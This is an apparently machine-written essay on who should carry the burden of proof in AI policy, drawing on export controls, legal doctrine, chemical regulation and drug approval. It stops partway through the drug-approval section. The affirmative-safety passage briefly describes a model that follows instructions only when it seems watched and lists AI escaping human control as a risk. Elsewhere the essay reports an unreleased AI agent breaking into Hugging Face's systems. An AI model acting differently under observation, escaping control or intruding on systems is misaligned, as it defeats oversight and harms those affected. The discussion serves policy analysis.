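# Who should carry the burden of proof when the effects of AI policy cannot be observed

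## What a burden of proof is, and why some policy effects cannot be observed

A burden of proof is the duty to establish a claim, and the side that has it loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. The law assigns the burden openly, in statutes and court rulings. In policy debates people tend to assign it without saying so, and the weaker the evidence, the more the outcome depends on who has the burden. Several debates about artificial intelligence (AI) are of this kind. Governments are considering whether to restrict the sale of advanced chips, the publication of AI models and the pace of AI development, and whichever way they decide, nobody will see what the other decision would have led to.

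Export controls are government rules that require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad. Since 2022 the United States has used them to limit Chinese firms' access to advanced AI chips. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model that beat leading American models on some benchmarks (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Suppose two people agree that the model is very good. One concludes that the controls have failed, because a Chinese company reached the frontier despite them. The other concludes that the controls are working, because Moonshot would have built something even better with more chips. Another benchmark would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about how good the model is.

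Both readers have real counterparts. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who then ran the American chipmaker Nvidia, called open models like Kimi "excellent" and opposed banning them. Huang had called the export controls "a failure" a year earlier, but his complaint then was that they had fuelled Chinese industry and cost Nvidia half its market there (Axios, 2025). On the other side, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Scientific American that the controls "constrained compute capacity for the Chinese AI labs". Chan's view gained some support within days of the launch, when Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it was running out of computing power. According to Fortune (2026), K3 could push Washington to loosen controls on America's own models so that its companies could stay ahead, or to take a harder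 line on China.

### Burden, standard and default

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. It is "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. The default is what happens if nobody meets the burden.

Who has the burden of proof matters far more when the standard of proof is demanding. Suppose a judge, after hearing everyone, thinks there is a 60% chance that the chip controls slowed Chinese AI. If supporters of the controls have the burden, they win under a "more likely than not" standard but lose under a 90% standard. If opponents have the burden of showing that the controls did not slow Chinese AI, they lose under either standard, because the judge gives their claim only a 40% chance. Under a 90% standard, whichever side has the burden loses whenever the judge's estimate is between 10% and 90%.

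Lawyers also divide the burden of proof into two parts. The burden of production is the obligation to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence is evenly balanced. Courts long used "burden of proof" for both, and in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor traced the confusion to the nineteenth century. A Massachusetts court had distinguished the two in 1833, explaining that the duty to produce evidence can pass from one side to the other during a case, while the burden of proving the fact stays, as a rule, where it began. O'Connor concluded that "burden of proof", standing alone, means the burden of persuasion, and that is now the ordinary usage. The distinction matters for AI because the two burdens can fall on different parties. A company could be required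 to hand over its test results, for example, while the government would still lose if those results were inconclusive.

*Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a U.S. Supreme Court opinion by Justice O'Connor, shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a case when the evidence is close. Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities, and the public schools of Montgomery County, Maryland, drew up a plan for his education, as federal law required. His parents thought he needed smaller classes, so they enrolled him in a private school and sought repayment from the county. After a three-day hearing, an administrative law judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden, and ruled for the schools. When a federal court moved the burden to the schools, the judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, or in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court eventually put the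 burden back on the party seeking relief, here the parents.

O'Connor gave a reason that applies beyond schools, which is that the person who "seeks to change the present state of affairs" should expect to bear the risk of failing to prove the case. Applied to AI, that principle does not always favour the same side. It puts the burden on people who want to lift export controls already in force, but also on people who want to ban publishing models where anyone may now do so. The Schaffers' best argument was that nobody should have to establish facts that only the opponent knows. The U.S. Supreme Court took this argument seriously but rejected it in this case, because the law already gave parents the right to see the school's records and to obtain an independent evaluation.

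O'Connor also remarked that very few such cases end with the evidence evenly balanced, so the burden of proof rarely decides them. The burden matters more in the AI disputes because they depend on an outcome that has no records. A hearing about a child's schooling, by contrast, can draw on the child's records, on teachers and on experts who have examined the child.

### The outcome nobody sees

What would have happened had the policy been different is the counterfactual. Statisticians have a notation for it. Take any unit that a policy might act on, such as a patient, a school or a country. Write Y(1) for the outcome if the policy applies to that unit and Y(0) for the outcome if it does not. The effect of the policy on the unit is the difference:

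Y(1) − Y(0)

Since the unit either gets the policy or does not, we can observe only one of the two values. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The textbook chapter *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of Joyce, a patient who would live four more years with the standard treatment and one more year with a new operation. The operation's effect on Joyce is 1 − 4, a loss of three years. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see the four years and never learn how long she would have lived with the operation.

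The dispute over Kimi K3 fits this notation. The unit is China's AI industry, the policy is the chip controls, and Y is the ability of the best Chinese model in July 2026, on an invented scale where K3 scores 100. Both sides accept that Y(1) is 100, but they disagree about Y(0), which nobody can measure. One side thinks Y(0) would have been about 100 or lower, because the chip shortage pushed Chinese engineers to work more efficiently. The Decoder, a technology news site, carried the argument that Moonshot built its own training software because it had too few chips. The other side puts Y(0) at 130. If the first side is right, the controls had no effect or slightly raised China's score, and if the second is right, they lowered it by 30 points.

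A missed forecast of China's AI progress does not measure the effect of the controls. Fortune reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Claude Fable until early 2027. A critic of the controls might count this error against them, but the analysts were wrong about Y(1), China's progress under the controls. If they had simply underrated Chinese engineers, their estimate of Y(0), China's progress without the controls, would also have been too low, and the difference between the two might be just as large.

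Researchers normally work around the fundamental problem with a control group, a set of comparable units not subject to the policy, whose outcomes stand in for the missing ones. If a trial randomly gives a drug to a thousand patients and withholds it from another thousand, the two groups will be much alike on average, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the drug's average effect. This method can estimate what the operation does on average for people like Joyce, but not what it would have done for her. Holland called this approach the statistical solution, and it needs many units.

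The alternative, which Holland called the scientific solution, can work with a single case. Someone who wants to know whether a switch controls a lamp flicks it and compares the lamp before and after. This comparison requires two assumptions. The outcome must not depend on when it is measured, and trying one condition must not alter the result of trying the other.

The statistical solution fails here because there is only one China and one rivalry between it and the United States, so there is nothing to average over. Other countries are poor comparisons because none closely resembles China, and because chips barred from China may go to them instead, so the policy changes their outcomes too. The light-switch method also fails, because lifting the controls next year would not restore the conditions that existed before them. Chinese laboratories would keep any software and domestic suppliers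 they had built up under the controls, and the AI of 2027 is a different technology from that of 2022. Releasing a model's weights worldwide on one day also leaves no unaffected region for comparison.

Holland warned that being unable to observe both outcomes does not make a policy's effects unknowable. Moonshot's shortage of computing power, for example, is evidence about them. Statisticians can also estimate the missing outcome from imperfect comparisons, though these estimates depend on assumptions that the data cannot fully check. The resulting evidence usually moves a fair-minded person somewhat without settling the matter, and the burden of proof then determines which side prevails.

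### Three disputes

Chip export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China by American and allied companies. In November 2026 the US government also moved to stop Chinese developers from renting American computing power in data centres abroad, as Rhodium Group's research note *Recursive Self-Denial* described the following month. We cannot observe how capable Chinese AI and China's own chip industry would have become without the controls. Before the new rule, the analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that easy renting abroad made part of the restrictions pointless, according to The Decoder, so a judgment about those restrictions would not apply to tighter ones. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation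 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot is an interested party, and if the cut-off happens, nobody will be able to observe whether it would otherwise have kept releasing every six months.

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights. The restriction at issue would stop a developer from publishing weights, or stop people in one country from using a model published elsewhere. After a release, people may see attacks and useful products that involve the model, but they cannot see how many would have come about anyway with other tools. If a government blocks the release, nobody can observe any harm or benefit it would have caused.

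A pause is a halt or enforced slowing of the development of more capable AI, by one company, one state or many. If there is no pause, nobody finds out whether the extra time would have made the technology safer. If there is a pause and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the pause prevented one or was unnecessary. How rivals would act during a pause is also unknown. Rhodium Group attributes to Anthropic and to many supporters of tight chip controls the argument that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows too, which ties the dispute over pauses to the one over chips.

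### Proving a danger and proving that a policy works

People on all sides of these disputes often confuse the question of whether an AI system is dangerous with the question of whether a particular policy would help. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) argues that a US ban on Chinese models would not remove the cybersecurity threat, because everyone else in the world could still get them. That could be true even if the models are very dangerous. Its other argument is about the danger itself. An unreleased OpenAI agent had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face used an open Chinese model, GLM 5.2, in its defence. The incident shows that a closed model can do damage and that an open one can help defenders, but it is only one incident and so provides little evidence about how often open models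 will help attackers.

Some invented figures may help to separate whether a model is dangerous from whether restricting it is worthwhile. Suppose a model would do 100 units of harm a year with no restriction and 98 under a national ban, because attackers would download it elsewhere. If the ban costs 5 units, it leaves society 3 units worse off, even though the model is dangerous. Another model would do only 10 units of harm a year, but a safeguard costing 1 unit would reduce that to 2. Restricting this model is worthwhile, although it is much less dangerous. In the notation, a claim that a model is dangerous concerns only the harm in Y(0), while a claim that a policy works concerns the difference between Y(1) and Y(0), and whether that difference is worth the policy's cost.

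The two claims also call for different evidence. Testers can learn something about a model's danger before its release, for instance by checking whether it can break into a practice network. Nobody can test a ban beforehand in the same way, because that would require a second world to try it in. So proving that a model is dangerous is not enough to justify a ban, and the model may still be dangerous even if people can get around the ban.

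A restriction can be wrong because the thing it restricts would have done little harm, or because the measure it uses does not work. A permission is wrong when it allows harm that a restriction would have prevented with acceptable drawbacks. The same side need not carry the burden of proof on both harm and whether the remedy works. Courts sometimes give the defendant the burden on particular elements of a claim, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the Schaffer case. A law on AI could likewise make developers prove that a model is safe and the government prove that its chosen remedy works.

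There are four competing views on who should carry the burden. The first is that whoever wants to restrict AI must prove the restriction is needed, and that the activity should go ahead until they do. The second is that whoever builds or releases AI must prove it is safe before going ahead. The third is that there should be no standing burden, and that each case should be decided by weighing the probability of harm against the consequences of a wrong restriction and a wrong permission. The fourth starts with the burden of production, under which whoever holds the evidence, very often the developer and sometimes the government, must produce it.

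## The view that whoever wants to restrict AI must prove the need

People who hold this view agree that AI should be permitted by default. They disagree about how strong the proof of need must be and whether every rule requires it or only burdensome ones.

### Who holds the view, and how strictly

In September 2024, five days before Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced whether he would sign SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that if policymakers wanted "highly committal policy", their evidence of the risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law could do more harm than good if its drafters did not understand the risks. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what people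 could already do with existing tools such as search engines.

The group gave no figure for this standard and did not define "highly committal". They were more willing to accept lighter measures. They thought transparency requirements would help people analyse the risks, and they wanted a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release. They also proposed a blueprint that would set out in advance how policy should respond to possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular capability. People who disagree about how likely a development is can still agree on what to do if it happens.

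The following July, all seventeen and three others published an article in *Science* that put more weight on producing evidence. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, said in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy could speed up research and so "avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". Bommasani suggested that governments encourage outside testing before release and protect good-faith testers, and acknowledged that people had used the demand for evidence to obstruct regulation in the past.

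In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line. He wanted governments to keep to the existing rules for computer systems until "we understand the marginal risks of AI". As an example of a past false alarm, he cited GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that many people had called too dangerous to release. He said that much stronger models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". That was a fair description of 2024, but it is harder to defend after an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Casado also left open who should research marginal risk and how anyone would know when the research was finished. If developers hold the data and nobody can make them share it, the condition for new rules may never be met. He also thought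 that export restrictions on chips had brought "limited but likely positive outcomes" for the United States. That effect cannot be observed, and he accepted much less evidence for it than he asked of AI regulation.

Newsom is often counted in this camp, and the message vetoing SB 1047 does contain its central demand, that a Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" (Newsom, 2024). The bill would have required the developers of large models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state board to oversee such models. But Newsom also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and most of the message is about the bill's design. The bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used in training. Newsom objected that smaller, specialised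 models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. These objections accept that AI can be dangerous but dispute how the bill addressed the danger, and the first is, if anything, a reason for a broader law.

Scott Wiener, the bill's author, called the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in a statement from California Senate District 11. Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li, one of Bommasani's co-authors, and other researchers for a "science-based trajectory analysis" of advanced models, as quoted in Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), counted prediction, modelling and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harms. That makes the burden much easier to meet, because a regulator no longer has to wait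 for people to be harmed. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest philosophical case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did. They reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model from which to derive them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their May 2026 essay for the same institute, added a sliding scale. A measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who do not themselves cause the harm, or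 bypasses ordinary lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. Each additional feature raises the bar further. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chip export controls as a modest measure by this test, but think they do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) calls for a different kind of proof. It grants that AI is risky, but asks at what point the risk arises and whether the proposed rule applies there or merely to anything labeled "AI". Supporters of a restriction would then have to prove both that the danger exists and that the rule addresses it.

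The US government has adopted this view as policy. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national framework (TheWrap, *Trump Signs AI Executive Order to Preempt State-Level Protections*, 2025). The order targeted state AI laws, though the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) notes that only Congress can override them. In September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for AI guardrails and wrote that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Two weeks later he announced an accord with the heads of AI companies that provides for internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

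At a summit in Shenzhen that November, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Other outlets quoted him as saying "robust regulation". Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) noted that the speech came days after Washington had moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. So the administration expects proof from people who want to restrict American AI companies, but has been willing to restrict those companies' Chinese rivals while the evidence on export controls is still disputed.

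### The arguments and what they assume

The argument from liberty starts from the idea that people should be free to act unless the government can justify limiting them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe it as a principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom based on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A licence requirement for AI models would rest on such a belief, because experts disagree about catastrophic risk and seem likely to keep disagreeing. Public funding for defences against AI-assisted attacks does not restrict anyone in that way, so it needs less justification.

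Under American constitutional law, governments that restrict speech because of its content already have to prove, in general, that the restriction is narrow and serves a compelling purpose. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California because the laws could deter parody and satire. It is less clear how far this protection extends to AI models. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that the First Amendment may protect a model's algorithms or outputs to some degree, and they examine how it and other constitutional limits would apply to a licensing scheme.

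The principle is most persuasive when the person who acts also bears the consequences. Much of the risk from a powerful AI system falls on people who never agreed to it, and they also have a claim to freedom from harm. The belief that a system is safe enough to release can also be a controversial one that reasonable people reject. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle therefore needs a further premise, that when a state permits a risk, it does its citizens no wrong comparable to restricting them.

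Another argument is that officials see the harm from allowing AI more easily than the harm from restricting it. If a government allows a medical AI tool and it injures someone, the victim can be identified and may sue. If the government blocks the tool, the patients it would have saved never find out. Officials who want to avoid blame will then restrict too much, and putting the burden of proof on them corrects for this. In AEI's interview *Regulating AI*, the researcher Bronwyn Howell said that "uncertainty is a two-sided thing" and that constraints that come too early also stop good developments. Narayanan and Kapoor add that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits lost to a restriction.

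But nobody can identify the people whom a successful restriction saved from an attack either, and someone who loses money to a fraudulent email rarely learns whether a model wrote it. The argument works only if officials neglect lost benefits more than they neglect prevented harms. That is plausible for a drug regulator, whom the public blames for dangerous drugs, but less plausible for governments that believe they are in a race with China and want their own companies to win.

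The third argument is that restrictions stay in force even after they turn out to be pointless, because agencies acquire staff and companies build their business around compliance. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that regulating each powerful digital technology as an emergency would permanently expand the government's power over what people may build and publish. They cite the 1990s, when the American government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and commerce.

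The same history shows that governments can withdraw a bad rule, since court rulings and executive action eventually undid most of those controls. One reversal in AI policy came faster, when Trump revoked President Joe Biden's broad October 2023 executive order on AI less than fifteen months after it was signed. A statute with an agency behind it would be harder to remove, but lawmakers can include an expiry date. The argument also requires mistaken permissions to be easier to correct than mistaken restrictions, which is not true of some decisions, such as allowing a developer to publish a model's weights.

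Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that precaution against speculative harms has no natural stopping point. They ask supporters of strong intervention whether they would ban open-weight models, require approval for every release, or stop researchers from moving between countries. If supporters cannot say where they would draw the line, each advance in AI will produce a demand for more control.

The two authors call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and further observation could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The authors think that catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend with disastrous results, is speculative, and that nuclear war is not. The definition depends on what people know about a risk,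 not on how large it is. Calling a risk speculative justifies waiting only if the observations will arrive before the harm does. Astronomers could track YR4 for years without making a collision more likely, but people learn about an AI system's behaviour partly by building and using it, which may itself cause harm. Speculation about benefits has no natural limit either, so someone who expects AI to cure most diseases can object to any restriction, however small the delay it would cause.

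Finally, regulators know least about a technology when it is new. Newsom called AI "still in its infancy", and Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens that rules written in advance suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to identify before deployment. In *How Should AI Be Regulated*, a podcast from Casado's firm a16z, the speakers argue that rules on development are easy to get around and soon become obsolete, and that governments should regulate harmful uses instead.

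Not knowing a new technology's effects is a good reason to delay regulation if the delay will reveal them. In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge argued that governments can steer a technology while it is new but do not yet know its effects, and that by the time they do, it is too entrenched to steer. *Radical Optionality* points out that institutions take years to build, so a government that waits for certainty may have nobody competent to act on it. Waiting also does not produce evidence by itself. Somebody has to collect it, and companies may have no reason to share what they know, which is why *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) treats missing evidence as a reason to require disclosure now. For forty years, a regulator in the United States had to prove its case without good access to the data.

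### Toxic chemicals, 1976 to 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over industrial chemicals. About 62,000 were already on the market and stayed there without review. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it presented an "unreasonable risk", taking its economic value into account, and then choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection. If a company sued, the EPA needed "substantial evidence" for its findings, a stricter test than courts usually apply to agency rules of this kind.

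The EPA also had difficulty getting data in the first place. Before it could require a manufacturer to test a chemical, it had to issue a formal rule and find that existing data were inadequate. It also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that companies made it in large quantities with substantial releases or exposure. The EPA therefore needed some data about a chemical before it could demand more. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that the agency needed only a more than theoretical basis for suspecting a risk, but each testing rule still took years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that the EPA had required testing for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals.

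For a new chemical, the manufacturer had to notify the EPA 90 days before starting production and hand over any safety data it had, but did not have to do any tests. Only about 15% of the notices included health or safety test data. If the EPA did not act in time, production could begin, so a company that had not looked for dangers was in a better position than one that had looked and found some.

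Asbestos was the EPA's strongest case. Researchers had linked it to cancer decades earlier, and the agency worked on a rule for ten years. In July 1989 it ordered a phase-out of almost all products containing asbestos. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved in the future counted for less, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

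The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous but objected mainly that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, without working out what milder measures, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses, would achieve and cost. The Act listed those measures, and the EPA had to show that none of them would be adequate. The judges also faulted it for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, since brakes without asbestos might cause more road deaths. By the EPA's own figures, banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over thirteen years. The judges thought no reasonable reading of the Act allowed this.

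In 2005 the Government Accountability Office counted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals that the EPA had restricted under the Act since 1976. One was asbestos, and another was the industrial compounds called PCBs, which the EPA restricted because Congress had ordered the ban. All five restrictions predated the 1991 ruling, and the EPA completed no others until after Congress changed the law.

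Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in June 2016, with support from both parties. It deleted the requirement that the EPA choose the "least burdensome" restriction. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and it considers cost only when choosing the restriction. It can order testing when it needs data to evaluate a chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be dangerous. It also has deadlines for evaluating chemicals and for acting on what it finds. For new chemicals Congress reversed the default, so production cannot begin until the EPA has made a decision. If the EPA has too little information to judge the risk, it must impose limits. For chemicals already in use, the EPA still has the burden of showing unreasonable risk.

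Results came slowly. In 2019 the EPA banned consumer paint strippers containing the solvent methylene chloride. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, though some chlorine manufacturers have up to twelve years to stop using it. Later that year it restricted methylene chloride more broadly and issued rules on three other solvents. Companies and industry groups sued again. In June 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, told a court that it would reconsider the asbestos ban, but in July it dropped the reconsideration.

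### How far the chemical record carries over to AI

The closest parallel is that AI developers know far more than any regulator about what their models can do, much as chemical companies knew more about their products. If regulators could not adopt new measures until somebody had established the marginal risk, and had no power to demand test results, they would be in the same trap that the 1976 Act created. Bommasani and colleagues avoid this trap by supporting transparency requirements, but Casado's version of the view does not avoid it.

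AI may be harder to regulate than asbestos. The danger of asbestos was hardly in dispute when the EPA lost its 1991 case over the remedy, but an AI regulator would often have to argue about both the danger and the remedy. Asbestos was also the same mineral at the end of a ten-year rulemaking, while an AI rule that took ten years would arrive many generations of models too late.

Other differences help the AI regulator. It would face a handful of leading developers, several of which publish safety tests voluntarily, whereas the EPA faced tens of thousands of chemicals. American asbestos use also fell without a general ban, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to around a thousand tonnes or less a year in the 2010s, partly because victims sued manufacturers. The EPA's failure in court therefore led to fewer deaths than it would have if companies had kept using asbestos at the old rate, although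 nobody can observe how many lives the 1989 rule would have saved. It is doubtful that lawsuits could do the same for AI. Mesothelioma, a rare cancer, is so closely tied to asbestos that a diagnosis was strong evidence of the cause. Few harms from AI can be linked to their cause so easily, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list uncertainty about causation among the limits of liability.

Defenders of permission by default can reasonably reply to the whole comparison that a regulator may fail because it is weak, even if the burden of proof is in the right place. The EPA lacked data, had to rule out every milder remedy, and had no deadlines. Congress could fix these problems without asking manufacturers to prove that chemicals already on sale were safe, and in 2016 it largely did. The EPA then restricted more existing chemicals in 2024 alone than in the 25 years after the 1991 ruling. This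 before-and-after comparison has no control group, and the timing suggests that it mattered who was president. Even so, the record supports the reply more than it supports the claim that a regulator with the burden of proof can never act.

However, the 2016 repair worked partly by lightening the burden, since the EPA no longer has to prove that no milder measure would work, and partly by making it easier to require companies to produce evidence. Anyone who uses this reply for AI is committed to giving the regulator similar powers, and must also account for how weak American agencies are. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to attacks than restrict models. They would defend hospitals and power grids better and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they concede that this takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the federal government has not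 been good at any of these.

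## The view that whoever builds or releases AI must prove it is safe

Supporters of this view think that nobody should build or release a powerful AI system before showing that it is safe enough. If the evidence was inconclusive, the developer could not go ahead. Under the old US chemicals law, companies benefited from not looking into the dangers of their products, and supporters want such ignorance to count against AI developers instead. Most would apply the rule only to the most capable systems, which would exempt products such as spam filters.

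### Affirmative safety and safety cases

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, describe how such a rule could work. Regulators would list the most serious risks and set a maximum probability for each, and a developer would have to present evidence that its activities kept every risk below the maximum. *Affirmative safety* suggests, as examples, 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI's help and for AI systems escaping human control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that catches society unprepared. It does not say whether these are chances per year or per model, so a regulator would have to decide. If outside testers had the burden of proof, a model would go ahead when they found nothing wrong with it, but under affirmative safety the developer would also have to show that it understood the system and had adequate safeguards.

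A developer's evidence of safety could come from a model's behaviour, its internal workings or its training process. In one behavioural experiment, called sandwiching, a novice trains a model by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to give answers the novice would approve of. A developer could show that it understood a model's internal workings by using its tools to distinguish two models that give identical answers, one of which follows instructions only when its inputs suggest it is being watched. Evidence from the training process would ideally include a mathematical guarantee. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that there were few formal guarantees for leading models, and that research on the models' internal workings had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

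The developer would present all this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil platform operators since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must identify the hazards, explain how it controls them and persuade the regulator. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three other researchers, sorts the possible arguments for an AI system into four kinds. A developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it would prevent one, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even if it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgment of credible AI advisers. Inability is easier to test than trustworthiness, but the argument from inability stops working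 as models improve.

Developers know the most about their systems, which is one reason to give them the burden of proof. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case about French nuclear tests in the Pacific, and the court refused. Judge Christopher Weeramantry dissented, reasoning that when an activity threatens irreversible damage, the party responsible should have the burden because it may hold most of the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI developers.

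The fact that developers hold the data does not by itself justify making them prove safety, because a law can make them hand it over and still leave the government to prove the danger. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Schaffer v. Weast. The case for shifting the burden to developers rests on incentives and fairness. A developer that loses when the evidence is inconclusive has a reason to look for better evidence, and perhaps to build systems that are easier to check. Developers also profit from a risk that other people have not agreed to bear. However, a company that must prove safety has a motive to choose easy tests. Drug regulators reduce this problem by making companies say how they will analyse a trial before they see its results.

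### Weak and strong precaution

This view comes from the precautionary principle in law, which has a weak and a strong version. Weak precaution means that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Its best-known statement is the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, under which governments should not put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage merely because they lack "full scientific certainty". This leaves open who has the burden of proof. A government may still have to justify a restriction, but it can do so with incomplete evidence. Someone can therefore accept weak precaution and still think that whoever wants to restrict AI must prove the need, though not with certainty.

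Strong precaution means that whoever proposes a risky activity must prove it safe. The UN General Assembly came close to this in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not proceed if people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. The usual reference is the *Wingspread Statement*, from a meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network, an American group, convened in Wisconsin in January 1998. It puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". Unlike the Rio Declaration, it applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious, and does not require precautions to be cost-effective. It does call for examining all the alternatives, including taking no action.

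International courts have mostly accepted only weak precaution. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice accepted that precaution might help to interpret a treaty but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. Weak precaution can still affect the outcome. When Canada challenged France's ban on asbestos, the appeal judges of the World Trade Organization ruled in 2001 that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority opinion among scientists, and the ban stayed in place. Ten years earlier, a court had struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban.

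Druzin and colleagues recommend strong precaution for AI, though they acknowledge that it does not yet have enough international support. They would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the products' potential adverse effects. This standard is far stricter than a limit on risk, and probably no drug or aircraft has ever met it.

### Drug approval since 1962

The United States has applied strong precaution to medicines for more than sixty years. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug if the agency did not object in time. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more data. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. In 1962 Congress required companies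 to wait for the FDA's approval and to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works.

A company starts with laboratory and animal studies and then needs the FDA's permission to test on people. It gives the drug to a few dozen volunteers to find a tolerable dose, and then to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Finally it runs "pivotal" trials, which usually assign patients at random to the drug, a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA reviews the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks, whereas the ceilings in *Affirmative safety* limit the risk whatever the benefit. Many cancer drugs are so toxic that the FDA would never approve them for a headache, and a fixed ceiling on harm would exclude them for cancer too.

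According to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, the FDA interpreted "substantial evidence" to mean two well-controlled trials. A drug that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of passing one trial by luck, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two independent trials (0.025 × 0.025).

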